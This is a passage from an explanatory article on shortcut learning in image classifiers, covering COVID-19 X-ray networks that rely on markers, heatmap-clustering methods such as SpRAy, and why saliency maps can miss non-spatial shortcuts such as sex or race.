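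The network's AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same collections but 0.76 on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, a loss of about half its advantage over chance. The researchers had expected the Valencia data to be safer for training because patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, although their images came from two collections made at different times. Networks trained on the Valencia data generalized no better, with an AUC of 0.995 on new Valencia images and 0.70 on the first dataset.

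Simpler networks showed the same gap, so network size didn't explain it. The gap also remained when the researchers counted Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in their X-rays. This check tested whether the gap came from a difference in what "positive" meant, since the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and some infected patients have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that research groups tend to publish instructions for training a model rather than the model itself, and the same instructions can produce different networks. His team therefore trained and examined hundreds of networks.

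The heatmaps were made with expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baseline images. The baselines were training X-rays of patients without COVID-19, so each heatmap shows which parts of an X-ray made its score differ from the scores of typical negative X-rays. Using these baselines also avoids a problem with an all-black baseline, which gives black pixels zero attribution even when they affect the score.

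Some of the maps highlighted the lungs, as they should. Many also highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the collections, or arrows and other annotations that occurred only in the images from publications and websites. Others highlighted the edges of the image, the diaphragm or the outline of the heart. The map for one COVID-19 X-ray was brightest in the bottom corners, and in the map for another only the diaphragm stood out. When DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each collection, the differences in the markers and at the borders were visible to the naked eye.

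To test the markers, they swapped them between one X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. They measured the model's output in log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of COVID-19. The output for the negative X-ray rose from −13.86, or about one in a million, to −0.01, or about an even chance. The output for the positive one fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of about 99%.

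A network might react to the unnatural edges that any pasted patch leaves, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. Their p-values imply that none of these lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative X-ray's score more. Adding the marker was enough to shift the network's prediction for the negative X-ray from confidently negative to uncertain. In the positive X-ray, other features kept the score high, and this test doesn't show whether those were signs of disease or more shortcuts.

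Heatmaps highlighted the shoulders and collarbones in COVID-19 X-rays but not in negative ones, although both show them. The researchers noticed that the shoulders tended to touch the upper border in the COVID-19 images and to lie slightly lower in the rest, so they guessed that the network responded to shoulders in the top corners. When they moved the shoulder region of a negative X-ray up into those corners, the log odds of COVID-19 rose from −11.24 to −4.77, and the new heatmap highlighted the shoulders. Again, only four of 1,000 random patches moved to the same place had a larger effect. The predicted probability of COVID-19 was still below 1%, so position alone did not change the diagnosis.

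These numbers describe individual images, so they show that the network responds to markers and shoulders, but not how many of its diagnoses depend on them. DeGrave and colleagues also checked their findings with synthetic X-rays, which again differed in markers and image borders.

Their results also cast doubt on external data as a safeguard. Networks trained to predict the patient's sex, or the direction in which the X-rays passed through the body, still had AUCs of about 0.95 or more on the other dataset. If COVID-19 patients differ from other patients in these ways in both datasets, a shortcut based on those differences will work in both. Some of the external AUC of 0.76 may therefore come from shortcuts too. The researchers conclude that real signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of the networks' performance. This is plausible, but no single experiment of theirs measures it.

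Other groups saw similar heatmaps. In *Automatic COVID-19 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (2021), the heatmaps rarely highlighted the inside of the lungs on any of the datasets. Networks tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on detected between 4% and 80% of the COVID-19 cases.

### Wires, tubes and the direction of the beam

Better data may not be enough to remove such shortcuts. Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, retrained ten published COVID-19 networks on 20,515 X-rays from 25 British hospitals. Many of the original publications had reported AUCs above 0.90. On 11,204 X-rays from Leeds that were not used in training, the retrained networks' AUCs were between 0.65 and 0.78. On 852 X-rays from Granada in Spain, they were between 0.59 and 0.71,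 although the Spanish hospital used a narrower definition of a COVID-19 case, which may explain part of the drop.

Harkness and colleagues then made heatmaps of COVID-19 cases that the best network had detected correctly. Grad-CAM consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. A finer method based on backpropagation also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports for giving drugs, and annotations on the image. Sick patients are more likely to have such devices, so the devices could well serve as a shortcut.

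The researchers say only that the maps possibly represent reliance on shortcuts, and their method warrants that caution. They name guided backpropagation in describing it, and Adebayo and colleagues found that guided backpropagation maps tend to trace sharp edges even when a network's weights are random. Wires, tubes and letters have very sharp edges, so the maps alone can't show whether the network used them.

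As a test, Harkness and colleagues cropped the X-rays to a box around the lungs, which removes most annotations, and retrained the three best networks. In Leeds, the cropped versions did slightly worse; the best network's AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.77. In Granada, two of the three did slightly better. The researchers attribute the loss in Leeds to the missing annotations. That explanation fits the result, but cropping also removes everything else outside the box, and retraining produces a different network. DeGrave and colleagues could be much more confident about the cause because they changed one marker and kept the network fixed. The cropped images still contained tubes and wires, which the new heatmaps highlighted as before.

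Cropping didn't help with another suspected shortcut either, the direction of the X-rays. They normally pass through the patient from back to front, but staff often reverse the direction for patients too ill to get into position. In the training data, 83% of the COVID-19 images were front-to-back, compared with 65% of the others. The direction affects how the heart's borders look, which may be why the heatmaps highlighted them. The best network raised more false alarms on front-to-back images, and its cropped version raised more still. However, patients too ill to stand are also likely to have other lung diseases, and the networks often mistook other kinds of pneumonia for COVID-19, so these diseases may explain the false alarms instead of a shortcut.

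### A shortcut inherited from a pretrained network

Developers with few images often start from a network that others have trained on a large general collection and add only a small classifier of their own. If the pretrained network's features mostly describe text labels, every classifier built on it may rely on those labels too. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* using PubMedCLIP, a network trained to match medical images with their captions, not to predict diagnoses.

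They built a COVID-19 classifier on its features, using NIH X-rays and the same online collection from which DeGrave and colleagues had taken their COVID-19 cases. This time the online collection also supplied some patients without the disease. Accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. The classifier correctly labeled all 45 NIH test images as negative, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative images from the online collection (40%). With so few images the exact rate is uncertain, but the contrast is large.

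Since PubMedCLIP makes no diagnosis, there is no "COVID-19" score for a heatmap to explain. Kauffmann and colleagues asked instead why the network represents two X-rays as similar. If $\Phi_k(x)$ is the value of feature $k$ for image $x$, the similarity of two images is $\sum_k \Phi_k(x)\,\Phi_k(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map of every feature for both images and combines the maps:

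$$R_{ij} = \sum_k R_i\big(\Phi_k(x)\big)\,R_j\big(\Phi_k(x')\big)$$

Here $R_i(\Phi_k(x))$ is the relevance of patch $i$ to feature $k$ in the first image, and $R_{ij}$ is the joint contribution of patch $i$ in the first image and patch $j$ in the second. The result is a set of lines between the two images rather than a single coloured map. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the strongest lines connected text-like annotations. The method did not require the diagnoses or a record of where each image came from.

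Ordinary LRP maps of the finished classifier suggest how this led to false alarms. The maps showed evidence for COVID-19 in red and evidence against it in blue, a distinction that maps of unsigned scores would have hidden. Annotations counted as evidence for both diagnoses, and the evidence against COVID-19 was concentrated in the upper right corner. Most of the negative training images came from NIH, where the annotations were fairly uniform. Negative X-rays from the online collection had different annotations, so they lacked the feature that marked an image as healthy.

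Kauffmann and colleagues' evidence on the X-rays consists of heatmaps and a pattern of errors that fits them. They did not edit the X-rays, and the two collections differ in more than their annotations, so another difference could have contributed. They did edit ordinary photographs. CLIP, the general-purpose network from which PubMedCLIP derives, relied on a logo in the lower left corner of some pictures of garbage trucks. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar shortcut, a copyright tag on horse photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues inserted a similar logo into test pictures of eight kinds of truck, the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP fell from 85.0% to 80.5%, and more than half of its errors were now other kinds of truck labelled as garbage trucks. Three classifiers built on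 other networks each lost less than one percentage point.

They then removed the internal features of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. Accuracy on the pictures with the logo returned to 85.0%, and accuracy on the original pictures didn't fall. This confirms the shortcut again, this time by changing the model rather than the image.

### Which of these shortcuts were spatial?

The two-step procedure worked so well on laterality markers, arrows and corner annotations because they are spatial shortcuts, meaning they lie apart from the lungs. A heatmap can highlight a marker without highlighting any lung, a viewer recognises the marker immediately, and a researcher can swap it for another without changing the rest of the X-ray.

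Many tubes and wires, such as chest drains, overlap with signs of disease, so a coarse Grad-CAM patch over a breathing tube could just as easily mean that the model used the tissue behind it.

Only some effects of the patient's position are confined to one part of the image. The shoulders appear in the upper corners, and DeGrave and colleagues could find and move them. But a patient who stands or lies differently also has a differently placed heart, diaphragm and lungs. Moving the shoulders tested only one of these effects, so the rise of about 6.5 in log odds may understate how much the network relies on position overall. The direction of the beam is even harder to test this way, because it changes the geometry of the whole image and swapping a patch cannot reverse it. The inverted greys at Mount Sinai also affect every pixel.

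Outside medicine, Kauffmann and colleagues found a way to apply the same procedure to a shortcut of this kind. They studied a simple program that detects defects in manufactured goods by comparing each photograph, pixel by pixel, with photographs of intact products. Its heatmaps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some weak scores scattered over the background that had no obvious meaning. The researchers then broke the scores down by fineness of detail as well as location, and found that the background scores came mainly from the finest detail in the image. They then removed some of this detail by shrinking the photographs with a different algorithm that smooths it out, and the share of defects that the program missed rose from 4% to 26%.

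## How can the heatmaps of a whole dataset be searched for a recurring shortcut?

Looking at heatmaps one at a time can easily miss a shortcut that occurs in only some of the images. Delzer and Bender point out that a model that relies on a shortcut can still produce a heatmap that looks fine, because the image may not contain the shortcut. Suppose a text tag appears on 20% of the photographs in a class. Ten randomly chosen heatmaps have an 11% chance of including none with the tag. If the tag appears on 1% of the photographs, an auditor has to look at about 300 heatmaps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Doing this for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take about 300,000 heatmaps.

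Averaging all the heatmaps of a class is quicker, and it can work when the shortcut is always in the same place. But the average dilutes a shortcut that is rare or changes position between images, and Achara and colleagues warn that it can hide patterns found in only part of a dataset. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to sort or summarise heatmaps without averaging them.

### Sorting heatmaps into groups

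Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts the heatmaps of a class into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each. SpRAy first computes an LRP heatmap for every image in the class, then shrinks each one to a 20 by 20 grid by summing the scores within each cell. This saves time and makes the groups more stable. Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave similar results.

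The next step builds a graph that links each heatmap to the few others most similar to it. Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if heatmaps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if not, and let $W$ be the table of these values. $D$ is a table with the number of links of each heatmap on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The groups can be read from the eigenvalues of

$$L = D - W$$

An eigenvalue is a number $\lambda$ for which some non-zero list of numbers $v$, here one number per heatmap, satisfies $Lv = \lambda v$. The reason it reveals groups is that

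$$v^{\top} L v = \sum_{\text{linked pairs}} (v_i - v_j)^2$$

This sum is zero only if every pair of linked heatmaps has the same number. If the graph has two unconnected parts, each part can have its own number, which gives two independent solutions and therefore two eigenvalues of zero. In general, there are as many zero eigenvalues as there are unconnected parts.

If we link each of three heatmaps that highlight a tag to the other two, and do the same for three that highlight a horse, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If we also link one tag heatmap to one horse heatmap, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The second is no longer zero, but the large jump after it, called an eigengap, still indicates two groups. SpRAy relies on the eigengap because real heatmaps rarely form completely separate groups.

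Finally, a standard clustering algorithm assigns each heatmap to a group, and a person looks at examples from each group and works out what they have in common. To decide which classes to look at first, Lapuschkin and colleagues rescaled $L$ so that classes of different sizes were comparable, then ranked the classes by their second-smallest eigenvalue. A low value suggests the class contains at least two nearly separate groups.

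### The horse tag and the aeroplane borders

They applied SpRAy to PASCAL VOC, a public set of photographs of 20 kinds of object, and compared two classifiers. One was a neural network that others had already trained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that summarises local edge patterns in eight areas of the image and computes a weighted sum of the results. The two classifiers recognised horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks images with the object above images without it, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

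For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse heatmaps. One highlighted the horse and rider, and another the hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition. The remaining two highlighted a copyright tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag at the bottom, because they came from the same website. The collection had served as a benchmark for years, apparently without anyone noticing the tags. When the researchers grouped the photographs instead of the heatmaps, or grouped the neural network's heatmaps, the largest eigengap indicated only one group, so the tag stood out only in the heatmaps of the classifier that used it.

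Editing the images confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. It no longer recognised the horse in a photograph once the tag was removed, and it detected a horse in a picture of a sports car on a meadow once the tag was added. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network. The researchers suggest that the Fisher vector classifier was prone to this shortcut because it has separate features for each area of the image, so it can easily learn a rule about one corner.

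The researchers already knew about the tag from individual heatmaps, so finding it again shows that SpRAy works on a known case. The neural network's shortcut for aeroplanes is better evidence that SpRAy can find new shortcuts, because the researchers had missed it when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had filled the missing strips of each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. In aeroplane photographs, these strips were mostly plain blue sky. SpRAy found a small group of aeroplane heatmaps that highlighted the top and bottom borders.

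To test whether the network really used the borders, the researchers made the photographs square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of the aeroplane photographs, with random noise in the strips lowering it most and a uniform sky blue least. Plain sky-blue strips also raised the aeroplane score of photographs without aeroplanes, more so at the top and bottom than at the sides. This is better evidence of the shortcut than the drop caused by noise, which might confuse a network simply because it looks unnatural. The shortcut was minor, since the network relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, and this may be why nobody had noticed it.

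### A thousand classes

With 20 classes, a person can compare the eigenvalues of each. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to ImageNet, where this would take far too long, by computing a single score for each class. For a given division $C$ of the heatmaps into groups, let $R(C)$ measure how far apart the groups are relative to the spread within them. The separability score is the average over a set $\mathbb{K}$ of such divisions, which differ in the number of groups:

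$$\tau = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{K}|}\sum_{C \in \mathbb{K}} R(C)$$

A high $\tau$ means that the heatmaps form distinct groups, possibly because the classifier uses a shortcut in some of the images.

The class "laptop" stood out because it had a cluster of almost identical computer-generated images, which showed the same laptop from the same angle with different patterns on the lid. In "garbage truck", the researchers found a watermark in the lower left corner, the same place as the logo that CLIP relied on. Some heatmaps for "stole", a kind of shawl, highlighted the heads of the mannequins wearing it. "Carton" had two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle and one in Latin letters at the bottom right, and "mountain bike" had a grey border.

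To check the score, the researchers judged whether each of 103 classes contained a likely shortcut: the 20 with the highest $\tau$, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. They describe these judgements as subjective. Among the top 20, a higher score was a good sign of a shortcut. In the other two sets, the score was hardly better than guessing, and even some of the lowest-scoring classes contained shortcuts. The score is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut. In a test with coloured digits, for example, the score stayed near zero for one class even though the model often misclassified other digits as that class when they had its colour.

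A shortcut whose heatmaps form a distinct group can also have little effect on accuracy. The researchers added some of the suspected shortcuts to every test image, whatever its class. A jigsaw pattern from the class "jigsaw puzzle" made accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck watermark had only a slight effect, although its heatmaps formed a clearly separate group.

Because SpRAy relies on differences between the heatmaps of a class, it can also fail when a shortcut is too common. If every horse photograph had the tag in the same place, all the heatmaps might highlight it, leaving no second group for SpRAy to find. In their 2026 comparison of ways to correct models that rely on shortcuts, Delzer and Bender used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained the confounder. They report that it performed poorly when very few images broke the pattern and when the features were complex.

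### Examining one neuron at a time

Another weakness of SpRAy is that it compares heatmaps by position. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, note that a watermark whose position varies between images would probably produce several groups instead of one. The horse tag, which produced two groups, is a mild example. With enough positions, each group could become too small to notice.

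*Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021) avoids this problem by examining individual neurons, the units that compute a network's features. A neuron that responds to a watermark may do so wherever the watermark appears. The study used the 2,048 neurons just before the final layer of a network trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to its images. Earlier research had found that neurons in such networks often respond to things people can recognise.

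For each class $i$, they took the training images that the network assigned to that class and computed each neuron's average output, $\bar r_j(i)$. They multiplied this average by the weight $w_{ij}$ that connects the neuron to the class score:

$$IV_{ij} = \bar r_j(i)\, w_{ij}$$

The result is the neuron's average contribution to the score. Selecting neurons by this average finds the ones the network uses for its predictions. An earlier method selected neurons associated with the network's mistakes, so it could miss a shortcut that gives the right answer on every available image.

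Singla and Feizi kept the five neurons with the highest values for each class and had workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, interpret them. For each neuron, the workers saw the five images that activated it most, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also saw versions of the images altered to activate it more, which can help when a heatmap is ambiguous. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers decided whether the highlighted feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. The researchers called the feature core if most workers chose the main object, and spurious otherwise.

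The study examined five neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, or 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Judging by the workers' answers, 160 of these pairs, spread over 93 classes, were spurious. In "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. These figures probably underestimate the problem, because the fourth and fifth neurons were spurious more often than the first three, which suggests that checking more neurons per class would reveal more spurious features. The figures also can't be extrapolated to all of ImageNet, since the researchers chose many of the classes for their unusually high or low accuracy.

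Labelling five images per neuron was enough to label many other images. For each spurious neuron, the researchers took the 65 training images of the class that activated it most, and asked workers to compare the heatmaps of the five strongest activations with those of the five weakest. For 152 of the 160 neurons, most workers said that both sets highlighted the same thing.

Singla and Feizi then tested whether ordinary networks use these features. They added noise to the highlighted regions in proportion to the heatmap's brightness, keeping it weak enough that a person could still recognise everything. One standard network recognised 95.4% of the pictures of drakes (male ducks) before noise was added. Noise on any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any of the core features, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6%. Averaged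 over classes, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much as noise on core regions in all four standard networks they tested.

This is stronger evidence than the heatmaps alone, because it measures an effect on the predictions of networks other than the one the neurons came from. But "spurious" here means only that a feature isn't part of the object, and water may still be a useful clue to ducks in new photographs. Singla and Feizi also caution that their method might miss non-spatial signals such as gender or race, which a heatmap may not be able to show.

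### Adding up scores by name

Hinns and Martens solve the problem of moving shortcuts by giving each region a name. Their Segment Attribution Tables use a second model to find parts such as "eyes", "mane" or "watermark" in each image. If $A_{xy}$ is the heatmap's score at a pixel and $M_i$ is the set of pixels in segment $i$, the segment's score is the average

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{|M_i|}\sum_{(x,y)\in M_i} A_{xy}$$

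They take the absolute value of the average and rank the segments within each image. They then combine the results for segments with the same name across all images, so watermarks are grouped together whichever corner they are in.

As a test, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras and put watermarks in random corners of some of the zebra photographs. Once about 15% of the training zebras had a watermark, it ranked clearly high in the table for a test set in which every image had one. Its effect on accuracy became clear only at much higher shares. With 25% of the training zebras watermarked, adding watermarks to the test images changed accuracy by only 3.6%. At the highest shares the change was 50%, because the network had learned only the watermark and classified every image without one as a horse.

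However, this shows only that the table can measure a shortcut somebody already suspects. The researchers had replaced "neck" with "watermark" in the list of twelve parts for the second model to find. If they had left "watermark" off, the table would have had no row for it. For the rest of the list, they asked ChatGPT for parts typical of the animals and edited its suggestions by hand. The second model can also choose the segments itself, but it may miss objects, misname them or fail to divide them finely enough. Hinns and Martens say choosing the names requires expert oversight.

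They also tried the method on photographs of people performing six actions, each in a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall. They compared a network trained only on these photographs with one also trained on photographs of the actions in other settings. For climbing, diving and fishing, the second network relied more on the person and generally less on the rock or water. But the person was the most important segment in only one of the six tables, so the extra photographs reduced the shortcut without removing it.

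### Who decides what a pattern means?

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists heatmap clustering among the methods that leave it to a person to decide which features are spurious. Anders and colleagues' results for "swimming trunks" show why software can't just report the most distinct group as the shortcut. They clustered scores from the layer inside the network where the groups were most distinct, which gave 32 groups. The two most distinct groups contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but don't define them. The separability score doesn't show that the third group is spurious and the first two are not.

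Recognising a pattern can also take special knowledge. Understanding the aeroplane borders, for example, required knowing how the researchers had made the photographs square.

Recent research has tried to automate part of this work. Achara and colleagues group the heatmaps of individual images by comparing them with those of a model trained to predict a sensitive attribute, so somebody has to name the attribute first. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that can process images. The researchers give it an empty picture, artificially activate one feature in the part of the model that processes images, and ask it what it sees. Larger language models gave better descriptions, but the researchers say that explaining such features without human help is still an open challenge. Even with a perfect description,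 such as "a mannequin's head", somebody would still have to decide whether a classifier should use that feature to recognise a stole.

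## Why can a heatmap miss a shortcut based on sex, race or colour?

A heatmap can reveal a shortcut such as a mannequin's head or a copyright tag because each is an object in a particular place. It gives each pixel or region one score, which shows where the model's evidence lies but not which property of that place the model used. Hair in a photograph has a colour, a length and a texture, and the heatmap would highlight the hair whichever of them the model responds to. If the task is to identify hair colour and length is a shortcut, the viewer can't tell from the heatmap which one the model has learned.

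### A shortcut that is everywhere

Suppose the X-rays from one hospital are brighter than the rest, and a model's score is just a weight $w$ times the mean brightness of the image's $N$ pixels:

$$f(x) = w\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{w}{N}$$

The gradient is the same at every pixel of every image, so the heatmap is flat even though the model relies only on the shortcut. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives each pixel $w x_i/N$, so its heatmap is the X-ray in different colours. Because bones are bright on an X-ray, a viewer could easily conclude that this model examines the skeleton.

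An experienced viewer could at least tell from a flat map that no region matters more than another, but not why. A model that measures how much redder than blue a photograph is, $f = w\,(\text{mean red} - \text{mean blue})$, has a gradient of $w/N$ with respect to every red value, $-w/N$ with respect to every blue value and zero with respect to every green one. If the software keeps only the largest absolute value at each pixel, as Simonyan and colleagues did, this map is flat too.

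Real networks usually combine such a shortcut with other evidence, and then even the warning can disappear. For example, an image might have 100 equally bright regions, ten of them in the lungs. Covering any region lowers the score by 1 point because it darkens the image, and covering a lung region lowers it by 1 more. Brightness then accounts for 100 of the 110 points on the map. But software commonly gives the lowest value the darkest colour, which here has the same effect as subtracting 1 from every region, so the viewer sees bright lungs on a black background.

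### Two properties of the same patch

The other model has a shortcut with a clear location, which it shares with the task evidence. The task is to recognise blond hair, and most of the blond people in the training photographs have long hair. Let $s$ be 1 if the hair is blond and 0 if not, and let $t$ be 1 if it is long and 0 if not. The model's score is

$$f = a\cdot s + b\cdot t$$

In a photograph of somebody with long blond hair, $s$ and $t$ are both 1. Covering the hair makes both of them 0, so the occlusion score of the hair is

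$$E_{\text{hair}} = (a\cdot 1 + b\cdot 1) - (a\cdot 0 + b\cdot 0) = a + b$$

Covering any other part of the photograph doesn't change the model's output. Every model with $a + b = 1$ therefore has the same occlusion map for this photograph, with a score of 1 for the hair and 0 for the rest, but these models can give completely different outputs for photographs of other people.

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Occlusion score of the hair (long, blond) | Output for short blond hair | Output for long dark hair |
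|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only colour | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Uses only length | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

LIME and SHAP give the same result if the hair is one segment, because they also only show or hide whole segments. Grad-CAM has a similar problem because it adds up all the features in each grid cell. If colour and length are two features in the same cell, its score there is proportional to $a + b$.

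Pixel-level gradients are a partial exception. Each pixel's gradient is $a\,\partial s/\partial x_i + b\,\partial t/\partial x_i$. Length may depend more than colour on the pixels where the hair ends, so the maps of two models could differ. But both maps would highlight hair, and a viewer would need to know what a length detector's map looks like to recognise one.

The proof also depends on choosing a photograph in which the shortcut and the task evidence agree. For short blond hair, the occlusion score is $a$ alone, and for long dark hair it is $b$ alone. Photographs like these, in which the two disagree, are rare in a confounded dataset, and an auditor would have to suspect hair length to pick them out. That auditor wouldn't need the heatmap, because the model's outputs for these photographs are also $a$ and $b$.

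### Lemons and hair colour

Müller and colleagues compared heatmaps for two real datasets: the lemon photographs and CelebA, a public collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs. In CelebA, the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the confounder was gender. They trained a small network with five convolutional layers and, like Singla and Feizi, made heatmaps of the five internal features that contributed most to each class.

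The heatmaps highlighted brown patches on bad-quality lemons, which are legitimate evidence, but for good-quality lemons they mostly highlighted the background, which suggested a shortcut. The confounder in this dataset is zoom. A lemon photographed from further away leaves more background in the picture, so the heatmaps showed an effect of zoom rather than zoom itself. A viewer would still have to work out why the background mattered.

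For CelebA, the heatmaps highlighted hair, foreheads and eyes, and Müller and colleagues judged that none of them made the gender shortcut obvious. We would expect this from the hair example, since a face shows a person's gender and many other things in the same place. The highlighted eyes and foreheads might have made a careful viewer suspicious, because a hair-colour classifier shouldn't need them. But the network could have been responding to eye or skin colour, or to the edge of the hair, and a viewer can't tell from the heatmap whether it was using one of these or gender.

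However, the comparison is weak evidence because the researchers judged the heatmaps by eye and used only one small network for each dataset. They also didn't check whether the hair-colour network used gender, for instance by measuring its accuracy on blond men. If the network didn't use gender, there was no gender shortcut for the heatmaps to reveal.

Heatmaps may also make viewers less likely to think of properties that don't belong to one part of the image. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), people who saw heatmaps named parts such as legs, tails and bellies as important to the classifier more often than people who didn't, and named general attributes such as colour and background less often. The study suggests supplementing heatmaps with information about properties of the whole image, such as brightness or contrast.

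### Can heatmaps explain only spatial shortcuts?

Müller and colleagues state as a general rule that heatmaps "can only explain spatial shortcuts", and give gender as an example of what heatmaps miss. They cite Viviano and colleagues for this rule, but that study did not test gender. Its confounders were the hospital, the direction of the X-ray beam, and a small box in the corner of some artificial images.

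Viviano and colleagues also tested whether networks that do better on shifted test sets have heatmaps that match an expert's outline more closely. They found no reliable relationship in the X-rays and concluded that the cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". They warned that their samples were small and the shifts large, and that strong conclusions would require more tests. They also noted that a confounder might lie inside the expert's outline, where their training methods would not remove it.

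The rule is therefore much stronger than the cited result behind it. The two small models support it better. They prove that a heatmap can look the same whether or not a model uses a non-spatial shortcut, but not that this happens with every such shortcut, every attribution method or every way of analysing the maps.

### Race in medical images

The best-known example of an attribute that isn't tied to a specific region of the image is race, which Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. They trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category rather than a biological one. On chest X-rays, the AUCs were between 0.91 and 0.99, even when the test images came from a different hospital system. The AUCs were between 0.87 and 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

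The researchers looked for a simple explanation and didn't find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, diagnoses and body build reached 0.65. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or a single type of equipment still predicted race well, so differences in equipment between hospitals are unlikely to explain the result.

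They then tested whether the information lies at a particular level of detail. A low-pass filter keeps an image's broad shapes and removes its fine texture, and a high-pass filter does the opposite. Networks trained on images filtered either way still predicted race well, though some of the high-pass images no longer looked like X-rays even to the team's radiologists. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, also reports results for networks trained on narrow bands of detail. The AUC for identifying White patients was between 0.84 and 0.87 with any one of five bands, from coarse to fairly fine, and 0.75 with the finest band.

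Removing any one part of the image made little difference either. Banerjee and colleagues divided the X-rays into nine squares and trained a new network with each square blacked out in turn. The AUC was 0.90 or 0.91 every time, so a marker in one corner can't explain the result. Networks trained on a single square reached an AUC of 0.87 or 0.88 with a square from the top row, but only 0.60 with the middle square of the bottom row.

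The researchers trained a new network for each test, so these tests measure what information the images contain. To find out what a given network used, they made Grad-CAM heatmaps for randomly chosen chest X-rays, mammograms, and X-rays of the hand and neck. Five radiologists examined the maps and found no anatomical structure that the networks consistently relied on.

The researchers also covered the highlighted part of each chest X-ray with a rectangle and tested the same network again. The table compares the result with those for other changes to X-rays from the same collection. It shows the AUC that Banerjee and colleagues report for identifying Black patients. The networks were not all the same type, so small differences in AUC mean little.

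| Change to the X-rays | New network trained on the changed images? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.94 |
| Brightest pixels, such as bone, dimmed | Yes | 0.96 |
| Shrunk to 160 by 160 pixels | Yes | 0.96 |
| Shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels | Yes | 0.63 |
| Lungs removed | No | 0.85 |
| Everything but the lungs removed | No | 0.74 |
| Highlighted region covered | No | 0.79 |

Covering the highlighted region lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.79, and the published version of the study gives a lower limit of 0.67 for this test. The highlighted regions may therefore have mattered, but the rest of the image still contained a lot of the evidence. The size of the drop is hard to interpret because a network can also do worse if it has never seen an X-ray with a rectangle on it. Banerjee and colleagues don't report the effect of covering an equally large area elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues included such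 a control by swapping random patches as well as markers.

Gichoya and colleagues call the heatmaps "non-contributory", meaning that they didn't help to explain how the networks recognise race. This was a favourable case for heatmaps, because race was the only thing these networks had to predict. In a disease classifier, race would be at most one influence among several, and the heatmap would mix it with real signs of disease. If radiologists can't find a pattern in heatmaps from the race networks, they are unlikely to find one in heatmaps from a disease classifier. But this inference rests on one attribution method with a coarse grid and on judgements by eye.

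Information about race may also be less widespread in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined echocardiograms, which are ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The study attributes the networks' partial success with race to known confounders that differ between racial groups. This is evidence against assuming that every medical image reveals race, though it doesn't contradict the X-ray results, since ultrasound shows different tissue in a different way.

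### Do disease classifiers use such attributes?

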